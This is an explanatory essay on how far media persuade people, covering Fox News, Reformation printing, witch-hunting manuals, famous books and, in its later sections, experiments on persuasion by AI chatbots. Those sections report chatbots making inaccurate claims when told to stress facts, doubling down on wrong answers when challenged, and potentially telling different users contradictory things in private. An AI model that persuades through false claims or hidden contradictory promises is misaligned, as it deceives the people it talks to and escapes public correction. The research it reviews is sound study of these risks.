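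Fox News still does not fit this explanation perfectly, because it shifted votes in a presidential election between candidates from two very familiar parties. The shift was small, however, and part of it came from turnout. An effect of this size would be very hard to find in an ordinary campaign experiment. If voters are evenly divided, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

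2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.005² ≈ 157,000

people in each group, or fewer if the researchers can adjust for how people were already planning to vote. Kalla and Broockman note that many of the existing studies are imprecise on their own, so any one of them could easily have missed an effect as small as that of Fox News, although their average is more precise. The channel also had much longer to work on its audience. A canvasser's visit lasts a few minutes, whereas some towns had been able to watch Fox News every day for up to four years.

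## What books and pamphlets have changed

People credit a few printed works with causing a religious revolution, a civil war and a wave of suicides, effects far larger than any that researchers have measured for a newspaper or television channel. These claims are hard to check because nobody randomly assigned who read the works. Sales figures are a poor substitute, since some copies go unread and people often buy books they already agree with. The Reformation offers better evidence because hundreds of towns had to choose whether to become Protestant, and only some had printers.

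### Printing presses and Protestant towns

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) estimates that nearly eight million books were printed by 1500, whereas *What is an Incunabulum?* (Fourie) gives about 20 million volumes for the first fifty years and almost 200 million for the next century. Martin Luther's theses against Church corruption began the Reformation in October 1517, and 30 of his publications sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520.

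The typical Reformation pamphlet had about eight pages and was cheap and easy to hide. Most people could not read, but a pedlar would recite the title to attract buyers, and a literate bystander might read out the rest. The audience was therefore larger than the number of copies, though nobody knows by how much.

Luther called printing "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace", and many historians believe that his movement depended on it. Others disagree. In a classic history of the printed book, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin dismissed "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press".

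Simple comparisons of cities give conflicting results. Of the leading German-speaking printing centres of the 1470s, 70% had become Protestant by 1530, compared with 32.6% of all German-speaking cities. But across Central and Western Europe, cities with a press were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant. Printers preferred large cities, university cities and the seats of bishops, and these features could themselves affect a city's religion. Rubin adjusted for these differences and for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli were based. After these adjustments, cities with a press by 1500 were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11.0 points more likely in 1600. He found no clear effect for 1530, although printing should have mattered most at the start.

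Rubin suspected that something he could not observe was hiding the effect. Towns with many literate clergy probably attracted printers early, but the same clergy would have slowed the Reformation down. To get around this, he used each city's distance from Mainz. The first printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, and the method of casting type was a trade secret, so presses spread outwards from Mainz. If distance from Mainz influenced a city's religion only by making a press more or less likely, it can reveal the effect of having one. In its simplest form, the calculation is

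effect of a press = (difference in share Protestant) / (difference in share with a press)

where both differences are between cities near Mainz and otherwise similar cities farther away. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the near cities and 40% of the far ones had a press, and that 40% of the near cities and 30% of the far ones became Protestant. The effect is then 10/20, or 50 percentage points. The persuasion rate corrects for exposure by a similar division.

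Rubin's own calculation, which also adjusts for the cities' other characteristics, implies that having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. He attributes the decline partly to politics, the spread of printing to more cities, and the Catholic Counter-Reformation.

These estimates are much larger than the plain ones, and the division magnifies any mistake. If, in the invented example, the near cities were four points more likely to become Protestant for reasons unrelated to printing, the true effect would be 30 points rather than 50. Rubin checked that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop or governed itself as a free imperial city. This is reassuring, but he could check only recorded characteristics. Mainz was also unusual because its archbishop was a leading prince of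 the Empire and had a financial interest in the indulgences that Luther attacked.

The result also depends on the statistical model. When Rubin used a model designed for yes-or-no variables such as having a press, the evidence was weaker, and the estimate for 1600 was negative but indistinguishable from zero. The journal version of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) still reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600. Presses probably helped the Reformation in its early decades, but the exact figures are much less certain.

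We can also learn little from these results about countries such as Spain, Italy and England, where all the cities in the data had the same religion. Most of the useful variation came from the Holy Roman Empire, a group of states centred on Germany. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, similarly question whether assumptions based on German printing hold elsewhere.

### Competition among printers

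A press could print for the pope as easily as for Luther, so in *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied what printers produced. They found that it depended on how many competitors the printers had.

City councils usually gave their official printing to a single firm, and most councils opposed the reformers at first, so a printer who published Luther risked losing this work. In cities with several firms, those without a council contract had less to lose and needed something new to sell. Few printers were zealots. Johan Knappe of Erfurt, for example, published both Luther's works and the papal bull condemning him. Competition also made books cheaper. Dittmar and Seabold report, in a summary for the LSE Business Review, that prices in a city fell by 25% when another firm entered the market.

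In an earlier draft with preliminary figures, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), Dittmar and Seabold used the wording of long book titles to classify religious publications as Protestant or Catholic. They trained their classifier on 459 authors whose religion was known, and it classified 86% of them correctly. They then compared 191 German-speaking cities. Those with at least two printing firms in the decade before Luther's theses produced over 200 more Protestant publications by 1554 than those with one. The difference was statistically significant only in comparisons within the same region.

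Cities with several printers may have had more curious and independent-minded residents, who would have welcomed Luther anyway. Dittmar and Seabold tested this using the deaths of printers between 1508 and 1517. A master printer's death often broke up a local cartel and let new firms in, and its timing presumably had nothing to do with the city's religious sympathies. They estimated that an extra firm made a city 18 percentage points more likely to produce at least 50 Protestant publications and 24 points more likely to produce at least 25 Catholic ones, so competition seems to have encouraged religious printing on both sides. An extra firm increased Protestant output more, by an estimated 134 publications compared with 56 Catholic ones.

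The method has weaknesses. A city with more printers usually has more printers' deaths, so Dittmar and Seabold adjusted for the number of firms in the previous decade. A death could also change what a city printed for reasons other than competition, such as the heir having different religious views.

Cities with more Protestant printing were also more likely to change their laws. From the 1520s, many cities passed laws that reformed worship and set up public schools. In the draft, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in Protestant publications between 1518 and 1521 was associated with a six to nine percentage point increase in the probability that a city passed such a law by 1554. This is only a correlation, though the 2019 version supports it with evidence from printers' deaths. The laws also show what councils decided, which may differ from what residents believed.

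Neither Rubin's study nor Dittmar and Seabold's can isolate the effect of a particular pamphlet, and pamphlets seldom brought about change on their own. They usually first influenced clergy and educated laypeople, who then preached to everyone else. RTLM seems to have influenced local leaders in Rwanda in a similar way. In Zürich, for example, a printer and his workers broke the Lent fast in Zwingli's presence, and the authorities arrested them. Zwingli defended them in a sermon, which then circulated as a pamphlet and opened a public debate.

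### A manual for hunting witches

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older, but in the fifteenth century some theologians began to describe witches as members of a satanic conspiracy that magistrates had a duty to destroy. The best-known statement of this view is the *Malleus maleficarum*, which the Dominican friar Heinrich Kramer published in 1487. It combined a theory of witchcraft that could persuade officials to hold trials with practical guidance on investigating and convicting suspects.

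Nobody knows how many copies of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual, circulated, but more than 800 survive. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) counted 28 editions from nine cities up to 1650. It examined when, if ever, each of 553 Central European cities held its first recorded witch trial. The odds of a first trial in a given year were about 30% higher when the number of recent editions rose from its average of 1.1 per decade to 2.8. The effect is modest because the odds in any one year were very small.

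This finding is weaker than it may appear because the number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year. Anything else that encouraged trials across the region at the same time could produce the same pattern. Doten-Snitker and colleagues expected trials to be more likely near the places that printed the book, but found no such relationship. They argue that books travel and that distance is a crude measure of who read them. This is reasonable, but it means they cannot tell from their data which cities' magistrates had the book.

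Local demand is an unlikely explanation for why printers produced the *Malleus*. Only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and three of those held none after 1489. Printers may still have been responding to demand from buyers elsewhere.

Some records link Kramer's book more directly to official decisions. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when considering charges against residents, and authorities in Trier explicitly used it to justify and conduct witch trials in the early 1580s. But the example of nearby cities seems to have mattered too. Cities were more likely to begin trials when their neighbours had recently held them, and well-connected trading cities were also more likely to begin them. Magistrates who had read the book might still have waited to see whether others faced consequences for holding trials.

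### *Common Sense*

Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*, a pamphlet attacking monarchy and calling for American independence, appeared in Philadelphia in January 1776. Within months Paine claimed that it had sold 120,000 copies, and he later raised the figure to 150,000. Some biographers have since put first-year sales at half a million.

Trish Loughran, a literary historian, challenged these figures in *The Republic in Print* (2007). She argued that colonial printers worked with hand presses, scarce paper and poor roads, and had no national market for a book on this scale. The pamphlet went through about 25 American editions in 1776. Half a million copies would have required an average of 20,000 per edition, but printers usually made a few thousand at most. Sceptics now put the upper limit at around 75,000, or 3,000 per edition. That would still be one copy for every 33 people in the colonies,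 and many more people read extracts in newspapers or heard the pamphlet read aloud.

The effect of *Common Sense*, which is commonly credited with turning Americans towards independence, is hard to separate from the effects of other events. Some people did credit the pamphlet at the time. George Washington wrote in spring 1776 that letters from Virginia described it as "working a powerful change" in men's minds. However, the colonies had been at war with Britain since April 1775, and a speech in which George III accused them of seeking independence reached Philadelphia at almost the same time as the pamphlet. Readers who changed their minds in the winter of 1775–76 could have been responding to Paine, to the king or to both. The pamphlet and the speech also spread through the colonies together, so no obvious group of towns received only one of them.

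Paine's influence may still have been considerable. Many colonists were already angry with Parliament but hoped the king would take their side, and Paine gave them an argument against monarchy itself. Such an argument can help people decide what to do about events that would have angered them anyway.

### *Uncle Tom's Cabin*

The sales of Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* are better established. It came out as a book in March 1852, after being serialised in a newspaper, and sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. British sales may have passed a million, mostly in unauthorised editions.

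A famous story illustrates the reputation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. When Harriet Beecher Stowe visited the White House in 1862, Abraham Lincoln supposedly greeted her as the little woman who had made this great war. Daniel Vollaro found in 2009 that the story first appeared in print in 1896. Letters that Stowe and her daughter wrote about the meeting do not mention the remark. Even if Lincoln said it, a pleasantry to a guest would be poor evidence about the causes of the Civil War.

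The novel had no obvious effect on votes either. The Free Soil Party, which opposed the spread of slavery, won about 10% of the vote in the 1848 presidential election but only about 5% in November 1852, eight months after the novel came out. Much of the drop came from New York Democrats returning to their old party, so it does not rule out some influence, but a book can evidently sell in enormous numbers without an immediate political result.

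Defenders of slavery took *Uncle Tom's Cabin* seriously. Southern authors wrote novels in reply, and in 1857 a Maryland court sentenced Samuel Green, a free Black minister, to ten years in prison for owning a copy. But the country was also arguing about the return of people who had escaped from slavery and whether to allow slavery in the western territories. The novel probably made some northern readers care more about these disputes, but historians have no good way to tell how many, or whether the Civil War would have come later without it.

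### *Werther* and imitative suicide

In Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a young man takes his own life after falling in love with a woman who marries someone else. Unauthorised editions and translations soon spread the book across Europe, so its total circulation is hard to estimate. Critics accused it of causing a wave of suicides, and Leipzig banned it. A few individual cases are plausible, including that of a young woman who died in Weimar in 1778, reportedly with a copy in her possession. But the records are too patchy to show whether suicides became more common. Goethe was concerned enough to add to a 1775 edition a verse in which Werther's spirit tells the reader not to follow him.

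In 1974, the sociologist David Phillips named the "Werther effect" after Goethe's novel, although his evidence came from newspapers. He found that suicides in the United States rose after front-page reports of a suicide, and rose more when the story got more publicity. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled later studies and estimated that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. They found no clear increase after general reporting on suicide.

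This is much better evidence of imitation than the stories about Goethe's readers, but it concerns the deaths of real, famous people. Some of the increase may come from grief, which people would have felt however newspapers covered the death. Research on fiction is thinner and less consistent. The 13% figure can't be assumed to hold for novels, and it doesn't show that *Werther* caused an epidemic.

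Coverage may also protect people. In an earlier study of Austrian newspapers, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had coped with a suicidal crisis without harming themselves.

### Billions of copies

A large circulation does not necessarily mean that people chose to read a book. Guinness World Records estimates that publishers have produced between five and seven billion copies of the Bible. Religious organisations give many of these away, for instance by leaving them in hotel rooms, where guests may never read them.

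Many estimates put the number of copies of *Quotations from Chairman Mao* above a billion, most of them printed during the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966. The Chinese state controlled the presses and organised the distribution, and people who did not carry the book or could not recite from it risked being accused of disloyalty. People could therefore have carried it out of devotion, caution or both. Readers' behaviour during those years cannot be credited to the text alone, because the state that distributed it could also punish them. The Communist Party stopped distributing the book in 1979.

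The Bible's influence is hard to infer from the number of copies. It once reached far more people than its circulation suggests, because churches taught its contents for centuries to people who could not read and did not own a copy.

### How print lasts

A printed text can affect people long after its author has died, partly because they can read it again. Someone who rereads a book after losing a job or a parent may respond to a passage that once meant nothing to them, even though the words have not changed.

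Teachers and other authors can also spread a text's ideas to people who never read it. Later witch-hunting manuals all included material from the *Malleus*, so a magistrate could follow Kramer's advice without owning his book. Translation extends a text's influence to new places. *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, by Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, reports that the share of European titles printed in languages ordinary people spoke rose from around 30% in 1500 to almost 60% in 1600, and that the shift from Latin began just after the Reformation did.

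Some texts have lasting effects because they change habits that people then copy from each other. The first printed mathematics books in Europe were manuals that taught merchants bookkeeping and calculation. In the 1560s the Antwerp cloth merchant Frans de Pape switched his accounts from Roman to Arabic numerals, as many other merchants did in that century. Merchants learned the new numerals from teachers and colleagues as well as from printed manuals. Once everyone used these numerals, children learned them without anyone consulting a sixteenth-century manual.

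Institutions can preserve an effect even more firmly. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 largely fixed the religious map of the Holy Roman Empire for several centuries, including differences that pamphlets had helped to create in the 1520s. Dittmar and Meisenzahl, in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, found that cities that adopted the new city laws later attracted and produced more educated people and grew faster. If printing helped to bring about those laws, it contributed indirectly to the growth, but so did the councils that paid for the schools and the teachers who worked in them.

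A constitution, like a judge's ruling, has force only because institutions back it. Each generation decides again how to interpret it and whether to obey it, so asking what the text did by itself makes less sense as time passes.

### The books that changed nothing

The famous cases are a biased sample, because people chose them for their supposed effects. Dittmar and Seabold's data contain more than 295,000 European publications from 1454 to 1600, most now known only to specialists. Many did not find readers at the time. *Print and the Reformation* describes how cautious early printers relied on a narrow range of medieval bestsellers and unsold copies piled up.

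The historian Bernard Bailyn counted more than 400 pamphlets about the dispute with Britain that appeared in the colonies by 1776. Most covered the same grievances and are now largely forgotten. Paine's *Common Sense* is famous partly because it was unusually well written, but also because the side it supported won the war. If Britain had won, historians might now cite it as an example of how little a popular pamphlet can achieve.

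Suppose 1,000 political pamphlets appear and five of them change the course of events. A researcher who studies only those five will conclude that pamphlets are very powerful, although only 0.5% of the pamphlets had that effect. Adding the next five most famous pamphlets will not help much, because they are famous for similar reasons. The researcher needs a sample that includes pamphlets that failed.

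The studies of Reformation printing come closer to this, because they include cities that stayed Catholic and publications that are now forgotten. Dittmar and Seabold compared the growth of 239 European cities and found that those which printed more merchants' manuals grew faster, but they found no robust relationship between growth and other kinds of printing. Faster-growing cities may simply have had more merchants to buy the manuals, so in their 2017 draft they tested the connection using the deaths of printers who specialised in them, and still found it. The writers of these manuals are far less famous than Paine or Goethe, so a list of celebrated books can also leave out some that mattered.

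## What a conversation can do that a printed page cannot

One of the oldest complaints about written texts is that they cannot answer questions. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates compares writing to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. Written words, he says, "always say only one and the same thing". He adds that a text reaches both people who understand it and people who have no interest in it, and that only its author can defend it from unfair attacks. Socrates thought a skilled speaker could do better by learning which kinds of people respond to which kinds of speech, and when to keep quiet.

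A chatbot seems to escape these complaints. It can reply to an objection, give more information when asked, tailor its words to one reader, and write something different to the next without either of them knowing. These abilities don't necessarily make its text more persuasive, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

### Replying to the reader

The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three online experiments with 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom. Their total of nearly 77,000 participants counts some people more than once.

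Each participant rated statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their opinion in writing. Those in the treatment groups then talked to one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 positions, balanced between left and right. Participants could leave after two turns without losing any pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect of the conversations by comparing final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

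Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a static 200-word message instead of having a conversation with the AI. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. The researchers report these advantages as 41% and 52%. (Dividing 2.94 by 6.1 gives 48% for GPT-4o, so the 41% may come from a slightly different calculation.) The advantage may be short-lived, since a month later the GPT-4o conversation and message had almost equal effects, at 3.2 and 3.0 points.

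A nine-minute conversation allows replies, but it also takes more of the person's time and contains more text than a 200-word message. A better test of the effect of replies would show some participants the transcript of another person's conversation. They would read just as many words and facts, but nobody would answer their own objections.

The experiment is much larger than earlier ones, some of which found no advantage for conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between four interactive designs and eight that used a single message. However, it appears to have measured how AI compared with human persuaders in each format. If conversation makes both more persuasive by the same amount, this comparison would show no difference between the formats.

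A text that can answer challenges can also produce arguments for its mistakes, a drawback Plato did not mention. MIT Sloan, a business school, describes a study of employees at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the more strongly its replies supported its original answer. Someone checking a printed report does not have to deal with such replies.

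### Bigger models, further training and more facts

Some chatbots in the *Science* study were much more persuasive than others, partly because they were larger. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computing used in a model's first phase of training, and each tenfold increase went with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. The pattern was clear among models that the researchers had given the same further training, but not among those that companies had trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers estimated a hundredfold increase in computing would add.

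Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models specifically to persuade. They trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of several possible replies would change a participant's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available Llama models, but only 0.6 points to the effect of models from companies such as OpenAI. In their July 2025 preprint, they put the smaller Llama's improvement at roughly 6 to 9 points, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The smaller Llama can run on a laptop, so persuasive chatbots don't have to come from a large company.

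Paine could revise *Common Sense* between editions, but like other pamphleteers, he could not measure which sentences had changed readers' minds.

What the chatbots wrote also mattered. The researchers randomly gave them one of eight instructions, and the one to emphasise facts and evidence worked best. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling the model to be persuasive. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction: deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, and moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's values. They may work better when a human uses them, because people may doubt that a chatbot has empathy.

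Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among all conditions. But Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so the claims themselves may not have caused the extra persuasion. An instruction to use facts could also make the replies longer or more confident.

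The same figure, 0.3 points per claim, gives a rough check on why conversation beat the static message. If only the number of claims mattered, a conversation with GPT-4.5 would have needed about 12 more claims than the message (3.6/0.3) to gain its extra 3.6 points, but the average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims. This suggests that something besides the number of claims helped, though the average includes weaker models, and the 0.3 comes from comparing instructions rather than formats.

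A conversation may persuade partly because it can offer help relevant to the person. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. A main reason for its success was practical help, such as naming particular vegan brands or universities to apply to, although the humans were better at asking questions. A book about veganism can also list brands, but readers have to find the list, and the brands may not be sold in their country.

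Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that readers will seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant. In the *Science* study, participants' opinions tended to change most in the conditions where they felt they had learned most, but the extra information was often less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the instruction to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the instruction to use facts lowered the share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

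The false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive.

In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical conversation. Those 500 conversations contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, so part of the effect may not be persuasion in the strict sense.

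### Tailoring the message

Personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people worry that chatbots will exploit what they know about a person's age, politics or personality. The study tested three methods: giving models participants' opinions and their explanations for them, training models on conversations that included this information and demographic details, and using the same information to select replies. On average, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the methods added more than one point.

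Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either GPT-4 or another person in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a working paper of which a version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of moving towards its view were 81.7% higher than the odds for people debating a human. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

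An 81.7% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose, for example, that 40% of people who debated a human moved towards their opponent. Their odds of moving would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Raising these by 81.7% gives odds of 1.21, so about 55% would move. The figure also doesn't measure how far each person moved, so it could be large even if most people shifted only slightly.

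Salvi and colleagues' 81.7% figure compares human debaters with a GPT-4 that had personal information, so it combines the effect of the information with any other advantage GPT-4 had. The effect of the information alone is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. GPT-4's lead over humans was statistically significant only when it had the information, but this does not establish that the information made a difference, because two fairly similar results can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

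Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots that had personal information with chatbots that did not, using enough participants to detect a gain of less than half a point. Their estimate is therefore a better guide to the average benefit of personal information in political conversations. The estimated benefit is not zero, and a campaign that talked to millions of people might still find it worthwhile.

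Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a large experiment in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to as many as nine personal attributes. On average, the tailored messages did no better than a well-written generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

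Tailoring can only help if different people respond best to different messages:

gain from tailoring = average effect when each person gets their own best message − average effect of the single best message

Suppose half of an audience is young and half is old, and one message moves the young by 9 points and the old by 7, while another does the reverse. Either message alone would move the audience by 8 points on average, but sending each group the message that works better on it would move the audience by 9. If the same message worked best for both groups, targeting would add nothing. The small effect in the *Science* study suggests that people's responses to political arguments are more alike than promoters of microtargeting assume.

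However, that study understates how much more a chatbot can tailor what it says than a book can. Participants in the group without personalisation also had a live conversation, so the chatbot could respond to whatever they told it. If someone objected to a policy's cost, it could discuss the cost without knowing the person's age or party. Giving the chatbot information about the person from outside the conversation added little.

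In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in conspiracy theories discussed their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its counterevidence to each person. Their belief fell by about 20% on average. A general book on conspiracy theories might never mention the detail that convinced a particular reader. But the conversations supplied evidence as well as tailoring it, so the drop cannot be attributed to tailoring alone.

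### How people treat a machine that argues

The effect of a conversation also depends on what people think they are talking to. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments he ran with S. Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told participants they were talking to either an AI chatbot or another person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had first said. People who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

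In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they presumably saw little point in arguing with it.

This design isolates the effect of believing that a conversation partner is an AI, since a language model wrote the replies in both groups. The study provides weaker evidence that people changed their minds because they argued less, since the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to argue less. People may also be more willing to change their minds about exercise than about immigration.

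Tomaino's study compared a chatbot with a person, not with a book. Participants seem to have thought of the chatbot's opinions as fixed, much as the opinions in a book are. The finding may help explain how AI can compete with people, including expert human persuaders (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026), but it does not show that a chatbot has the same advantage over print.

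People may still object when a political campaign uses a chatbot to contact them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of a campaign contacting voters about an issue they cared about. Either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot made the contact, to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people considered the chatbot less acceptable, more threatening to their autonomy and less beneficial. It also made them more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and less favourable towards the organisation responsible. It did not as clearly reduce their willingness to take part in the conversation.

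Openly trying to persuade people had a similar drawback even when the campaigner was human. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not ask about leaflets or books, so we cannot tell from their results whether people would object as strongly to an AI-written leaflet.

These findings are compatible with Tomaino's, because people can disapprove of something that nevertheless changes their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality while it asked for charitable donations. The changes affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect whether they gave. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants also judged a contact they had only read about. A chatbot might persuade people while damaging the reputation of the campaign that used it, and an experiment that measured only opinions would not detect the damage.

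### A text that everyone can see

A chatbot can also tell different people different things in private. A campaign's chatbot could tell a motorist that the party will cut fuel tax and tell a cyclist that the party will raise it. If the campaign printed both promises in one leaflet, readers would notice the contradiction. None of these experiments compared a message everybody could see with one that varied secretly between readers, so they do not show whether secrecy makes a text more persuasive. The small benefit of personal information gives some reason to doubt that secrecy would help, but the chatbots in those experiments were not making contradictory promises.

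Errors are harder to find and correct when a chatbot tells each person something different in private. When a critic finds a mistake in a pamphlet, the correction applies to every copy. Defenders of slavery could write novels in reply to *Uncle Tom's Cabin* because its readers had all read much the same story. A chatbot may make a false claim only once, to someone who doesn't know it is false, and nobody else will be able to rebut it.

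The *Science* study is an example. Its chatbots wrote 668,823 messages, and two professional fact-checkers examined 198 of them, or about 0.03%. The researchers used those 198 to confirm that an AI system's ratings largely agreed with the professionals', and relied on the AI system for the rest. They have not published the raw conversations, to protect participants' privacy. This is a good reason, but it means most people cannot read what the chatbots told participants, whereas anyone can still read *Common Sense*.

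Outsiders can sometimes criticise what a chatbot says in private. Users can share screenshots, and a journalist can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times and publish the answers. The journalist's test reveals little about what the chatbot tells other users if its answers depend on who is asking. The company that runs the chatbot may have all the conversations, but it may be reluctant to publish evidence against its own product. Private persuasion also predates chatbots. A canvasser can make different promises at different doors, but can visit only so many houses in an evening.

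A public text also helps people act together. Suppose 1,000 tenants share a landlord, and each will withhold rent only if at least 300 others seem likely to do the same. A leaflet under every door convinces 400 of them. They all know their neighbours have received it, and they can discuss it on the stairs, so a rent strike has a reasonable chance of starting. If a chatbot instead convinces 600 of them in private conversations, none of them knows about the others, so they all pay. The chatbot could tell each tenant that hundreds of others agree, but the tenants would have to trust it.

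Churches and political movements have used books to organise, because members can quote the same passage to each other and argue about what it means. Chatbot users can organise too, as they did in the campaign to bring back GPT-4o, but that campaign formed around OpenAI's public decision to remove the model, not a text they had all read.

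## How far AI conversation changes attitudes and actions

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate an opinion before and after a conversation. But a new opinion affects the rest of the world only if it leads to a vote, a purchase, a donation or some other action. Some researchers now ask people how they would vote, or let them donate real money or sign a real petition.

### Chatbots in three elections

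*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short conversation with AI could change support for a candidate. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers chose the candidate at random and told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

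Likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that this was four times the effect of traditional video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Across all participants, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who talked to the pro-Trump one ended up 2.9 points apart.

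The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 national elections. In both countries, people who had talked to chatbots backing opposing candidates ended up about 10 points apart. They had moved about five points from their earlier ratings towards their chatbot's candidate. The gap shrank by more than half when the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Without facts, the chatbot arguing for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

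Lin and colleagues found a much bigger shift on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances. Among 193 people without an extreme view of the measure, those whose chatbot argued for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued against it. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns have more effect on ballot measures.

A rating on a scale may not predict a vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Senior author David Rand said about one in 25 Americans and roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles switched, according to *Studies* (2025), an AFP report in The Star. The candidates' net gains were smaller. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share who would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points.

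About half of the people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot already intended to vote for her, so her gain of 2.1 points implies a persuasion rate of about 4% among the rest. This is within the 3 to 8% that DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated for Fox News using their broader measure of its audience. However, the Fox News figure is based on votes cast, in some towns after years of watching the channel, while the chatbot figure is based on what people said minutes after a conversation. The chatbot figure also assumes that nobody would have changed their answer without the chatbot, because the American experiment had no control group that discussed a neutral topic.

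Rand acknowledged that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". The American participants still had about two months of campaigning ahead. In Kalla and Broockman's studies, the effects of contact this early from ordinary campaigns had usually faded by election day, and the American experiment does not show that a chatbot's effect would last until then.

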